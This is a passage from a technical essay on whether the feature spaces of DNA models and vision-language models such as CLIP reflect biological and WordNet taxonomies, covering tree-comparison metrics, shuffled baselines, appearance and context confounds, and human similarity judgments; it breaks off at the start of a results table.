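The larger groups in the column on descent are two of the four main branches of placental mammals listed in *The genome diversity and karyotype evolution of mammals*. Euarchontoglires contains primates, rodents and rabbits. Laurasiatheria contains carnivores, bats, horses, and the order that includes both whales and cattle. In *OrthoMaM*, a tree of 12 mammals based on 118 gene segments groups rabbits and rodents with macaques, chimpanzees and humans, and groups dogs with cows. These groupings appeared in every repeat of the analysis on resampled data.

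Primates are therefore closer relatives of rodents and rabbits than of dogs, and dogs are closer relatives of seals than of monkeys. Biologists took some time to agree on the first point. Cannarozzi, Schneider and Gonnet (2007), in *A Phylogenomic Study of Human, Dog, and Mouse*, compared whole genomes and found "overwhelming support" for grouping primates with carnivores and leaving rodents out. In *The human phylome*, 44.3% of 14,883 gene trees also placed rodents outermost, slightly favoring that arrangement. But when Foley, Mason and colleagues compared 241 placental genomes in *A genomic timescale for placental mammal evolution* (2023), they found relatively little conflict over the relations between orders. Carlisle and colleagues (2023) describe the grouping of Euarchontoglires with Laurasiatheria as widely accepted and place the remaining uncertainty nearer the root.

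The timing partly explains the difficulty. *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation* dates the split between the primate side and the rodent–rabbit side to about 80 million years ago. The split between primates and carnivores is perhaps 10 to 20 million years older, a short interval compared with the time since.

Lineages also change at different rates, which adds to the problem. The tree of 61 mammals in *Pan-mammalian analysis of molecular constraints underlying extended lifespan* has branch lengths that reflect how much the sequences changed. Adding them up gives roughly 0.2 between a rhesus macaque and a dog, 0.35 between the macaque and a mouse, and a little under 0.4 between the dog and the mouse. The mouse's lineage changed much faster than the others. These three distances nearly satisfy the ultrametric condition, but average linkage would join the macaque to the dog first, even though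 the macaque shares a more recent ancestor with the mouse. A model that reproduced genetic distances perfectly could therefore place monkeys nearer to dogs than to mice.

WordNet places primates, rodents, rabbits and their relatives, carnivores and bats directly under placental mammals, so it doesn't show which of these orders are closest. It groups seals with whales as aquatic mammals. Studies that derive distances from WordNet often count the links between two entries, and these counts depend on how many intermediate categories its editors entered. Dog is six links from seal, five from monkey and four from bat.

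WordNet also gives some words several parents. It lists dog under both canine and domestic animal, so it is strictly a network and not a tree. Clustering can group dogs with wolves or with other domestic animals, but it can't represent both at the same level. Everyday categories overlap in the same way, and researchers usually study them by asking people to judge similarity.

Finding that dogs lie near primates supports the claim that both are mammals, and little more. The narrowest group by descent that contains dogs and monkeys also contains rabbits, bats and whales. A better test would be whether dogs lie closer to seals than to monkeys, and whether monkeys lie closer to rabbits than to dogs. Researchers could run this test on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, since ImageNet has a sea lion class and several rabbits and hares. A network that relied mainly on fur and legs would probably place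 dogs closer to monkeys than to seals.

### Models of DNA and of species

For models that learn from data about species, evolutionary descent is the natural reference. Evo 2 is a language model from the Arc Institute that predicts DNA sequences. In Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Pearce and colleagues studied its activations for more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Their reference was a tree based on 120 bacterial genes, in which the distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them.

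Related bacteria share stretches of nearly identical DNA, which would produce similar activations whatever the model had learned. To reduce this effect, Pearce and colleagues chose random stretches of 4,000 nucleotides from each species, totaling about 5% of its genome. They averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 over the second half of each stretch. Then they linked every species to its 27 nearest neighbors by angle and measured the distance between two species along the shortest chain of links. This distance rose with evolutionary distance, except for the largest distances, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria.

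They also trained a projection onto ten dimensions so that the angles between species would match the evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that they had held out. The second figure is the better guide, because the projection was fitted to the distances between the training species. The ten dimensions contained about 70% of the variation in the activations, so the evolutionary signal is substantial.

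It is less clear what the signal consists of. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four nucleotides predicted a species' position in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Related bacteria have similar frequencies, so a model could place them close together without representing any branching. A high correlation of distances also doesn't guarantee the right branches, as the macaque, dog and mouse illustrate.

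A stricter test builds a tree from the vectors and compares its branches with those of the reference. Each internal branch splits the species into two sets. *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026) applies this to insect images, with a vector of 768 numbers for each genus, and scores the result by the Robinson–Foulds distance:

$$\mathrm{RF}(T_1,T_2)=|S(T_1)\setminus S(T_2)|+|S(T_2)\setminus S(T_1)|$$

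$S(T)$ is the set of splits in the tree $T$, so the formula counts the splits that appear in only one of the trees. For a dog, a seal, a monkey and a rabbit, the correct tree separates the dog and seal from the monkey and rabbit. If another tree pairs the dog with the monkey, each tree has one split that the other lacks, so the distance is 2, the maximum for four animals.

Photographs of species carry a weaker evolutionary signal than DNA, because unrelated animals can look alike. *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) measured how closely a network's vectors for birds follow the birds' evolutionary tree. The vectors scored below 1, the value for traits that drift at random along the branches, but they were still clearly related to descent. The signal was stronger in a few directions.

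Some models also receive the taxonomy during training, so finding it in their vectors is less informative. *RAGenome* (2026) is an extreme case. Its vectors for 100 vertebrates separate mammals by order, but the model builds these vectors from the names of each species' order, family and other ranks.

BioCLIP 2 (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) is a milder case. It starts from CLIP, a vision-language model whose image and text encoders were trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Training then continued on 214 million images from about 952,000 taxa. Many of the labels list the ranks from kingdom to species, so two finches of the same genus share most of their label.

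Gu and colleagues' evidence on evolution is a t-SNE map of Darwin's finches. In the original CLIP, warbler finches, the oldest branch, mix with tree finches. With more training data the two groups separate, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the layout matches the evolutionary tree. But warbler finches also have the smallest beaks, and the map orders the birds by beak size from left to right, so it can't show whether the layout reflects descent or appearance. t-SNE also doesn't reliably preserve the relative positions of clusters.

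They also trained on scientific names without the other ranks. Accuracy at classifying fish habitats fell by only 1.3%, which suggests that the full list of ranks is not essential for that task. However, a scientific name begins with the genus, so these names still include part of the taxonomy.

Even explicit labels don't guarantee a consistent hierarchy. In *Beyond Flat Labels*, Tao, Sastry and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier BioCLIP on a large collection of photographs of living things. It chose the right species 51% of the time but the right order only 27%. Each species belongs to only one order, so many of the model's answers must contradict each other. When they made the model choose the kingdom first and work downward, with only valid options at each step, its species accuracy fell to 5%.

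Tao and colleagues attribute this to training that treats every label except the picture's own as equally wrong. A lion and a wolf are different species but belong to the same order, so treating them as a mismatch is correct when comparing species but wrong when comparing orders. They retrained BioCLIP to compare labels only within a rank, and species accuracy in the top-down test rose to 34%. This suggests that a usable hierarchy may require training designed for it.

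### Trees from vision-language models

*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, by Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to extract trees from general-purpose models. They studied 13 vision-language models, including nine versions of CLIP, using classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB, which covers 200 kinds of bird.

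For each class, they averaged the vectors of training photographs, of text descriptions, or of both. They clustered these averages by cosine similarity with average linkage, and gave each new parent the average of its children's vectors, rescaled to length 1. To name the parents, they compared each parent's vector with those of text descriptions based on WordNet. They then used an assignment algorithm to find the closest overall match without using any name twice.

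One of the resulting trees, from the image encoder of a model called SigLIP, joins CIFAR-10's bird and deer under "avifaunal," an adjective for the bird life of a region, which doesn't fit the deer. Perhaps photographs of both animals tend to show woods and fields, although we can't confirm that from the tree alone. Because the method assigns a name to every merge, a taxonomic name is no evidence of a taxonomic group.

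#### Scoring the trees

Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees with three ontologies, which are large formal systems of concepts: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Some of these contain loops, so they removed links until none remained, but concepts could still have several parents. For each parent in an extracted tree, they found the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the classes below it. They then scored each link from a parent $u$ to a child $v$ by the number of steps $\delta$ between their concepts:

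$$S(u\to v)=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{0.5\,\delta}\right)$$

Each link is scored by the length of the downward path from the parent's concept to the child's. It gets 1 for one or two steps, 0.67 for three, 0.5 for four, and 0 if there is no such path. The tree's score is the average over all its links.

This measure is lenient. Suppose an ontology divides things into animals (dog and cat) and vehicles (car and truck). A tree that pairs dog with truck and cat with car is as wrong as possible, but four of its six links still receive full marks because the concept for each pair is "thing," which is two steps above every class. The models' average scores of about 0.77 for Yago and 0.88 for SUMO and OpenCyc are hard to interpret without the scores of random trees.

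Differences between trees are more informative. Trees from text were more plausible than trees from images by an average of 0.015, with a spread of 0.032. The difference is small but statistically significant. But image trees scored slightly higher for CIFAR-10 when compared with SUMO, and clearly higher for the birds when compared with Yago.

The models identified 74% of photographs by picking the most similar class when the class averages came from image vectors, compared with 52% when they came from text. Most of this gap comes from the bird dataset, where the figures were 75% and 4%, compared with 69% and 63% on ImageNet.

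Schwalbe and colleagues also compared the image tree and the text tree of the same model. They counted the deletions, insertions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, then divided by the number of edits needed to delete one tree and build the other from scratch. The averages were between 0.56 and 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes differ by about 0.54. By this measure, the trees from a model's two encoders are no more alike than random trees, even though training brings matching pictures and captions together. The shape of the trees may contribute to that result. The ImageNet trees were 51 levels deep on average, while a balanced tree for 1,000 classes needs only 10, so many merges must have added just one or a few classes to a large cluster.

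They conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them plausibly. Over 156 experiments, the correlation between classification accuracy and plausibility score was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for Yago. However, these experiments combine four datasets. CIFAR-10 has the highest accuracy and low plausibility scores, while the bird dataset has the lowest accuracy and nearly perfect scores against two of the ontologies, perhaps because all its classes are birds. Such differences between datasets could produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and plausibility don't conflict within a model. One version of SigLIP had the best average accuracy of all 13 models and also the most plausible trees according to SUMO and Yago.

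#### Classifying by walking down the tree

A tree that summarizes a feature space well should also work as a classifier. Schwalbe and colleagues started each photograph at the root, moved to whichever child had the more similar vector, and repeated this until they reached a class. They compared the result with choosing directly among all the classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Average depth of tree | Accuracy, direct choice | Accuracy, walking down |
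|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 | 87% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 21 | 63% | 35% |
| CUB | 200 | 25 | 49% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 68% | 18% |

Small error rates add up in deep trees. If each choice were right 95% of the time, all 20 choices for a photograph would be right only 36% of the time. Errors are also likely when a class lies at the edge of its group, because its photographs may be closer to the average of the neighboring group. On average, ImageNet photographs followed 39% of the correct path. With trees built from images, 26% of ImageNet photographs reached the right class, compared with 3% with trees built from text.

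The losses on the larger datasets mean the trees leave out much of what the models use to tell classes apart. The feature spaces may still have a hierarchy, because representing a broad and uneven group by one average vector is crude, and a binary tree forces choices between groups that may have no natural order.

With early stopping, the walk ended and returned the parent if a photograph was less similar to the best child than about 99% of the training photographs had been at that point. On the three larger datasets, this brought answers closer to the last correct point on the path through the model's own tree, but no closer to the right class in SUMO. For ImageNet, that distance averaged 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without it.

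Finally, Schwalbe and colleagues tried to correct the trees. They trained a small network to move the CIFAR-10 vectors of four models toward the nearest valid tree in SUMO. After training, 71% to 89% of the original distance to the target remained, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Most of this drop probably comes from moving the vectors at all, rather than from the SUMO hierarchy itself, because accuracy also fell by 9 to 14 points when the target was the model's own tree with two classes swapped at random.

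## Likeness in meaning and likeness in appearance

A feature space can contain a clear tree and still group animals by how they look. Dogs and monkeys are a poor test because they are related and also look alike. Better tests use relatives that look different or unrelated animals that look alike.

### Semantic, visual and contextual similarity

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, use a narrow definition of semantic similarity, under which only positions in a taxonomy count. By this definition a dog is similar to a wolf but not to a leash, although dogs and leashes are related in meaning. Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, turn these positions into a distance:

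$$d(u,v)=\frac{\text{height}(\text{lcs}(u,v))}{\text{height of the whole hierarchy}}$$

Here $\text{lcs}(u,v)$ is the narrowest group that contains both classes, and a group's height is the longest path down from it to a class. In the toy hierarchy, which has height 3, dog and cat meet at "mammal" and are 1/3 apart. Dog and trout meet only at "animal" and are 2/3 apart. A whale and a shark would also be 2/3 apart, no matter how alike they look.

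Visual similarity is likeness between images, and it is much harder to define than semantic similarity. Brust and Denzler compared five semantic and five visual measures on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The visual measures ranged from differences between pixels to how often image classifiers confused two classes. The semantic measures had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with one another, partly because all five relied on WordNet, while the visual measures averaged only 0.17. A study that rules out one kind of visual similarity may therefore not rule out the others.

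Contextual similarity here means likeness between the settings in which things usually appear. Whales and sharks both appear in blue water, and lizards can end up near plants in the feature space for a similar reason. A network receives the whole photograph, so context is part of its input, but the distinction between an animal and its surroundings still matters. In *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015), a soccer ball is close to a football helmet in network features but far from it in WordNet. Both objects are round, and both tend to appear on grass with players around them, so the cosine can't distinguish similar shape from similar context as the explanation.

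The similarity between two photographs can also differ greatly from the similarity between their captions. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two city scenes with a cosine similarity of 0.96 according to an image model. One caption mentioned red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire, and a text model gave the captions a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of a small bird on a branch showed the reverse, with 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the images. The image and caption scores differed by more than 0.4 in only about 2% of the pairs in the dataset, but these pairs show what a measure responds to.

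Three pairs of animals are useful for the same reason. In WordNet, the narrowest category that contains both members of each pair is "vertebrate":

| Pair | Shared appearance | Shared setting | Relative of the first animal that looks different |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale and shark | streamlined body, fins | open sea | hippopotamus |
| bat and bird | wings | sky, when in flight | horse |
| snake and eel | long body without legs | usually little | turtle |

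If a network places whales near sharks, the cause could be their similar body shape or the blue water in the photographs. Snakes and eels help separate these explanations, because they have similar shapes but most snakes live on land. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include whales, sharks, snakes and an eel, so researchers can test these two pairs without new photographs, but the dataset has no class for bats.

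### Hierarchical Angular Separation

Testing selected pairs says little about a whole taxonomy. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, introduced a measure that covers every group in WordNet that contains ImageNet classes. They call the property it measures Hierarchical Angular Separation. A feature space has this property if the vector for each group is more similar to everything inside the group than to anything outside it:

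$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w)$$

Here $u$ is a group such as "mammal," $v$ is any class or smaller group inside it, and $w$ is any concept outside it. Broader groups that contain $u$, such as "animal," don't count as outside. For images, the vector $h_u$ is the average over the photographs of all the classes in the group.

Real feature spaces satisfy this only approximately, so Nguyen and colleagues count the exceptions. Let $s_u$ be the cosine between the group and its least similar member, and let $O_u$ be the set of outside concepts. The violation percentage is the share of outsiders that are at least as similar to the group as that member is:

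$$\text{Viol}(u)=\frac{|\{w\in O_u:\cos(h_u,h_w)\ge s_u\}|}{|O_u|}\times 100\%$$

As an example, suppose the mammals are a dog, a monkey and a whale, and the fish are a shark and a trout. A layer produces two numbers, which happen to measure how much a picture looks like a land animal and how much like a sea animal. The dog is (10, 0), the monkey (10, 1) and the whale (2, 10), so the mammal average is (7.33, 3.67). The trout is (0, 10). The table shows the cosine of each concept with the mammal average for two possible positions of the shark:

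| Concept | Shark at (5, 10) | Shark at (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| monkey | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| whale | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| shark | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| trout | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| fish average | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The whale is the least similar mammal, so its similarity of 0.61 is the threshold. With the shark at (5, 10), the shark and the fish average both exceed the threshold, so two of the three outsiders (67%) are violations. With the shark at (1, 10), no outsider reaches the threshold, so the percentage is 0. The fish group's percentage is also 0, so the whole tree satisfies the condition.

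Yet in that second arrangement the whale is very close to the shark and far from every other mammal. Its cosine is 0.995 with the shark, 0.29 with the monkey and 0.20 with the dog. The measure misses this because it compares members and outsiders only with a group's average, not with each other.

### Why averages need a shuffled baseline

A group's average is similar to its members simply because it contains them. Suppose that $n$ class means all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so there is no hierarchy among them. The dot product of their average with any one of them is $1/n$, and the average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine is

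$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cosine with any class outside the group is 0. A group of a husky, a teapot and a trombone would therefore have a cosine of 0.58 with each of its members and 0 with every other class. Every tree over these classes would have a violation percentage of 0, however absurd its groups. The same concern applies to *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), which compares photographs of a class such as dogs with the average for a broader category such as vertebrates.

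To control for the effect of averaging, Nguyen and colleagues randomly reassigned the classes to positions in the WordNet tree, recomputed the averages and calculated the percentage again. The shuffled groups keep their sizes and are still affected by averaging, but they no longer correspond to real categories. If the real taxonomy has clearly fewer violations than the shuffled ones, averaging alone can't explain the difference.

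Parents and children can also share photographs, and therefore the same random noise. To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues replaced every photograph's vector with random numbers. The violation percentage was only 1.19%, which would suggest a nearly perfect hierarchy. But the shuffled tree also scored 1.19%, so the first percentage is misleading without the second.

They then divided the photographs of each class into two halves and compared group averages from one half with members and outsiders from the other. The percentage for random numbers rose to 76%. This is above 50% because the threshold depends on a group's least similar member. If a group has two members and all the similarities are random, there is about a two in three chance that an outsider will be more similar to the group average than the less similar member is. Splitting the photographs hardly changed the results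 for real images.

### Results for images

Nguyen and colleagues used the ImageNet training photographs and a version of CLIP with an image encoder called ViT-L/14. They made one change to the definition to limit the influence of outliers: the threshold ignores roughly the 5% of members that are least similar to the group. These are the average violation percentages, all with split photographs:

| Vectors | Real taxonomy | Shuffled taxonomy |
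|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| untrained encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| birds, untrained encoder | 33.6% | 66.3% |
| birds, trained CLIP | 3.8% | 41.2% |

The rows for birds come from the CUB dataset, which has its own taxonomy. This is a useful replication because a network can't do well on it merely by separating animals from artifacts. Results for untrained encoders stayed between 28% and 30% across several designs, including one that isn't a transformer. Giving each subgroup equal weight in its parent's average, regardless of its number of photographs, made little difference.

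The most surprising result is in the first row. The pixel vectors are the photographs' color values, with no network involved, yet they have about half as many violations under the real taxonomy as under a shuffled one. Averaging hundreds of photographs keeps little more than the main colors and their rough positions. Blue water around sea animals and green leaves around birds may explain much of the result, although Nguyen and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

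Research on the human brain gives another reason to take simple image properties seriously. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes experiments with "texforms," pictures of animals and objects distorted so that people can't recognize them but the local texture and coarse shape remain. The parts of the visual cortex that prefer animals or objects showed the same large-scale pattern of responses to texforms as to the originals. The brain can evidently get some information about broad categories from a picture without recognizing what it shows.

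The results for trained CLIP are stronger, but the size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Before training, the real taxonomy had about half as many violations as a shuffled one, and after training it had about one eleventh as many. In percentage points, however, the gap between them barely grew, from 29 to 30, because training reduced violations by 25 points for the real taxonomy and by 24 for shuffled ones.

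The scores for shuffled trees probably improve because CLIP separates individual classes more clearly, which keeps any group's average closer to its members. Better knowledge of the taxonomy can't explain that improvement. The comparison in points somewhat disadvantages CLIP, since a score of 2.95% can't fall much further. The ratio is good evidence that training strengthens agreement with WordNet, but the fall from 27.9% to 2.95% overstates how much of the change reflects hierarchy.

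### What the percentage leaves untested

Because WordNet doesn't show which orders of placental mammals are closest, Hierarchical Angular Separation doesn't require dogs to be closer to primates than to rodents, or the reverse. A model could score 0% with either arrangement.

The carnivore group is where the measure comes closest to addressing the question about dogs and primates. Most of ImageNet's roughly 160 carnivore classes are dogs, so the carnivore average is mostly a dog average. The condition requires bears and cats to be closer to this average than primates are, which is nearly the test for a faithful hierarchy.

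A failure there would be almost invisible in the published averages. Each group has about 1,350 outside concepts on average, so a violation percentage of 2.95% corresponds to about 40 of them, twice the number of primate classes. If all 20 primate classes were violations for the carnivore group, its percentage would rise by less than 2 points, and the average over all 375 groups would rise by about 0.005 points. The modified threshold could hide the failure completely, because the 5% of carnivores it ignores could include all four bear classes. A list of the carnivore group's violations would be more informative here than any average.

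The percentage also doesn't separate the effects of meaning from those of appearance or context when all three would place the same categories near each other. Blue backgrounds would help keep one species of shark near another, and the score would improve just as it would if the model recognized sharks by their anatomy.

### How captions pass the hierarchy to text

Before training, the CLIP text encoder's vectors for category names have many more violations than the image vectors do. Photographs of dogs and wolves share colors and shapes, but the spellings of "dog" and "wolf" give no sign that the animals are alike. The text vectors reach low percentages of violations only after training on pairs of images and captions.

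Nguyen and colleagues attribute the change to captions at different levels of generality. One photograph of a Labrador may have the caption "Labrador," another "dog" and another "animal." Training pulls the vector for each caption toward its photographs. The vector for "dog" therefore moves toward the average of photographs of many breeds, while the vector for "animal" moves toward a broader average. The text vectors end up arranged much like the image vectors, although nobody specified that dogs are animals.

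#### The proof and its assumptions

To prove that this can happen, Nguyen and colleagues simplify the problem. They keep the image vectors fixed and optimize one text vector per concept directly, without a text encoder. Their simplest version uses a linear loss, which rewards a high dot product between an image and its own caption and penalizes high dot products with the other captions. A further penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the vectors from growing without limit. The best text vector for concept $k$ is then

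$$a_k=c_k\left(\bar z_k-\xi_k\bar z\right)$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average of the images with caption $k$ and $\bar z$ is the average of all images. The numbers $c_k$ and $\xi_k$ depend mainly on how many images have each caption. Because $c_k$ is positive, it has no effect on cosines.

The proof requires each image vector to equal a fixed prototype for its class plus independent random noise that averages to zero. Every concept must appear as a caption, with the same number of images from each class below it, and each group's prototype must be the average of its classes' prototypes. Under these conditions, the average of the image vectors captioned "dog" is the dog prototype plus a little noise.

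What remains is to show that the noise and the subtraction of $\xi_k\bar z$ don't disturb the order of the similarities too much. If they move each prototype by at most $D$, and the shortest prototype has length $\rho$, any cosine changes by at most $4D/\rho$. The difference between two cosines changes by at most twice as much:

$$\tau=\frac{8D}{\rho}$$

If a group's image vector is closer to a member's than to an outsider's by more than $\tau$, the text vectors have the same order. The violation percentage for text is therefore no higher than the percentage for images, provided the image count includes near-violations, where the member is closer by $\tau$ or less. This holds with high probability if $D$ is less than $\rho/4$. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result for InfoNCE, the loss that CLIP uses, but only if the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough.

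The theorem doesn't cover the real image vectors tested. For those vectors the required inequality fails, and $\tau$ is larger than 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines. One reason is that the proof allows for the worst case, in which vectors move in the most damaging directions. In the calculation with real vectors, they all move along the same line, so much of the disturbance cancels.

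#### Experiments with scrambled captions

The mechanism can work even where the proof doesn't guarantee it. Using CLIP's real image averages, Nguyen and colleagues calculated the best text vectors under the linear loss. The violation percentage was 2.95% for the images and 9.6% for the resulting text vectors, so the transfer was good but introduced new errors. When they shuffled the broader captions among the images, using each caption as often as before, the text vectors' percentage rose to 54%. With image vectors from an untrained encoder, it was 27% with the correct captions and 62% with the shuffled ones.

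They also trained three versions of a smaller CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, with both encoders learning together. The version with captions from all levels of WordNet had the fewest violations in its text vectors from the first epoch onward. Violations fell less when the captions named only the narrowest classes, and they stayed high when the broader captions were scrambled. This supports the explanation better than the calculation does, because the image vectors were not fixed in advance.

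Ordinary web captions are messier than these and also contain information about which words occur together. But if the mechanism matters in practice, some of the hierarchy in CLIP's text vectors would be copied from the hierarchy in the images, including whatever part comes from fur or blue water, so it would not be independent evidence that the model sorts animals by meaning.

The copy is also only approximate. Gideoni and colleagues compared the cosines between images with the cosines between their captions. The typical difference between cosines was 3.3 times as large for separate image and text models as for two text models, and 2.9 times as large even for CLIP's own two encoders. Hierarchical Angular Separation depends only on the order of similarities, so both encoders can score well even though their distances differ. This may partly explain why Schwalbe and colleagues extracted such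 different trees from the two encoders of a single model.

### Visual and semantic dimensions in networks and people

A similarity score combines everything that two things have in common. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) separated the components of similarity in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used 4.7 million human judgments in which a person chose the odd one out of three objects. They simulated the same task for the image classifier VGG-16 by finding the two images with the largest dot product and rejecting the third.

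They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices. The method was weighted toward dimensions that apply to few objects and allowed no negative values, so that each dimension could stand for a recognizable property. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from VGG-16, rated each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. A third expert resolved disagreements.

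The human dimensions were mainly semantic, such as being related to food. VGG-16 had more dimensions that were visual, such as being round or green, or that mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias toward visual dimensions. It was smaller in CLIP, so training on captions seems to reduce the bias without removing it. A check based on a language model's text vectors gave a similar result, so the raters' habits probably didn't produce the difference.

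The overall correlation between human and network similarities was moderate, at 0.55. VGG-16 had a dimension that looked like "animal" and resembled a human one, but some animals had very low values on it, while cages and wire mesh had high ones. Perhaps many of the animals in its training photographs were behind bars, which would make the similarity contextual, though texture could also explain it. Mahner and colleagues also found many cases in which the network's choice matched people's but had a different basis. A network could therefore put dogs with monkeys, as a person would, because of something other than their both being mammals.

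An image classifier can group things by meaning where parts of the human visual cortex group them by appearance. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) studied objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys and a rattle in the shape of a butterfly. These are objects by category, but these parts of the cortex respond to them as they do to animals. AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, grouped them with objects instead. Its similarities had a correlation of 0.60 with a model that groups the look-alikes with objects and 0.07 with one that groups them with animals.

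The network's grouping matched the taxonomy, while the visual cortex's grouping followed resemblance. But AlexNet may have separated toys from animals by plush fabric, shiny plastic or a plain background, without representing that toys aren't alive. Its grouping also depended on which examples it was trained to classify together. When Duyck and colleagues trained it further to separate animals from ordinary objects, without showing it any look-alikes, it placed the look-alikes even closer to objects. When they included look-alikes among the animals, the grouping reversed, with correlations of 0.57 for the animal model and 0.16 for the object model.

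### Controls for appearance and context

A claim that a network groups animals by meaning needs at least the two baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used, raw pixels and an untrained copy of the same network. Pixels alone aren't enough, because measures of visual similarity agree so poorly with one another. Both baselines should go through the same averaging, splitting and shuffling as the trained network, since otherwise a difference might come from the procedure.

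To test whether context affects the distances between categories, researchers can cut the animals out of their photographs, place them all on the same neutral background and recompute the class means. They can also swap the settings, so that whales appear on grassland and hippopotamuses in the open sea. If whales then move away from sharks, the water accounted for some of their nearness. Cutouts look unnatural and may disturb a network for other reasons, so researchers should also apply the same treatment to animals whose positions aren't in dispute. Mahner and colleagues changed the colors, shapes and backgrounds of images, and the network's dimensions mostly responded as expected from their labels.

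Pairs matched for appearance provide the most direct test. For whales, one can compute

$$\cos(\text{whale},\text{hippopotamus})-\cos(\text{whale},\text{shark})$$

A positive value means that the closer relative is nearer despite looking different. Snakes can be compared with turtles and eels in the same way, and dogs with sea lions and monkeys. Each value should be compared with the value computed from pixels, because a trained network's features may fit the taxonomy much better than pixels do even if the difference is still negative.

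Pictures can be matched in appearance more closely than real animals can. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, tested people with "visual anagrams," generated pictures that look like one thing in one orientation and something else in another. The same image can therefore show an animal or an object, with nearly all of the simpler visual features held constant. People's vision still distinguished the animate interpretation from the inanimate one. Researchers could run the same test on a network if they first checked how much rotation alone changes its activation vectors.

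## Fine distinctions and broad divisions compared with human judgment

A list of nearest neighbors mostly tests the lowest levels of a hierarchy, so it can look sensible even if the broad groups are scattered. To test the broad divisions as well, researchers compare a network's distances with people's similarity judgments.

### The odd-one-out task and its noise ceiling

A common test is the odd-one-out task, which Mahner and colleagues used. A person picks which of three pictures is least like the other two, and the network's choice is the picture left out of the pair with the largest dot product. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

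*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives three examples of choosing the odd one out from three images. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks both choose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most networks choose the cat, apparently because of background color and texture. People disagree with one another about the third set, which shows lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle.

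Such disagreements limit how well any network can match human answers, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, which measures how often people agree with each other. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected five answers per triplet. They held out one answer at a time and checked whether it agreed with the majority of the other four. If four people reject the starfish and one rejects the cat, each of the four agrees with the majority and the fifth does not, so that triplet scores 80%. The ceiling is the average over all triplets.

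The name "ceiling" is a little misleading, because a network can score above it. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare a network with the majority answer of all five people, so a network that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%. The ceiling is roughly the score that an additional ordinary participant would get.

### THINGS and Levels

The largest collection of such judgments is THINGS, the source of the 4.7 million choices that Mahner and colleagues used. It contains judgments from 12,340 people on 1,854 objects, with one picture per object. The dataset covers less than half a percent of the approximately 1.06 billion triplets these objects can form. The triplets are random, so nearly all of them compare very different things, and THINGS provides little evidence about close relatives.

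To test several levels separately, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second dataset, Levels, from 473 people. It uses ImageNet photographs in three kinds of triplet:

- Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories.
- Fine-grained triplets show three pictures from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

They merged ImageNet's classes into 717 broader ones before sampling, so all dog breeds counted as one category. This removes the overrepresentation of dogs that affects neighbor lists and maps.

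People answered class-boundary triplets fastest, with a median of 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 for fine-grained and 3.3 for coarse-grained triplets. The instructions let them decide by meaning or by appearance, so they may sometimes group a red telephone booth with another red object. Levels therefore measures agreement with people rather than with a taxonomy.

### How ordinary networks score

The supplement to the same study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), gives every network's scores before any training on human judgments. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, medium and large image classifiers that learned from ImageNet's labels. The two DINO networks learned from images without labels, SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and CapPa learned to write captions.

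| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
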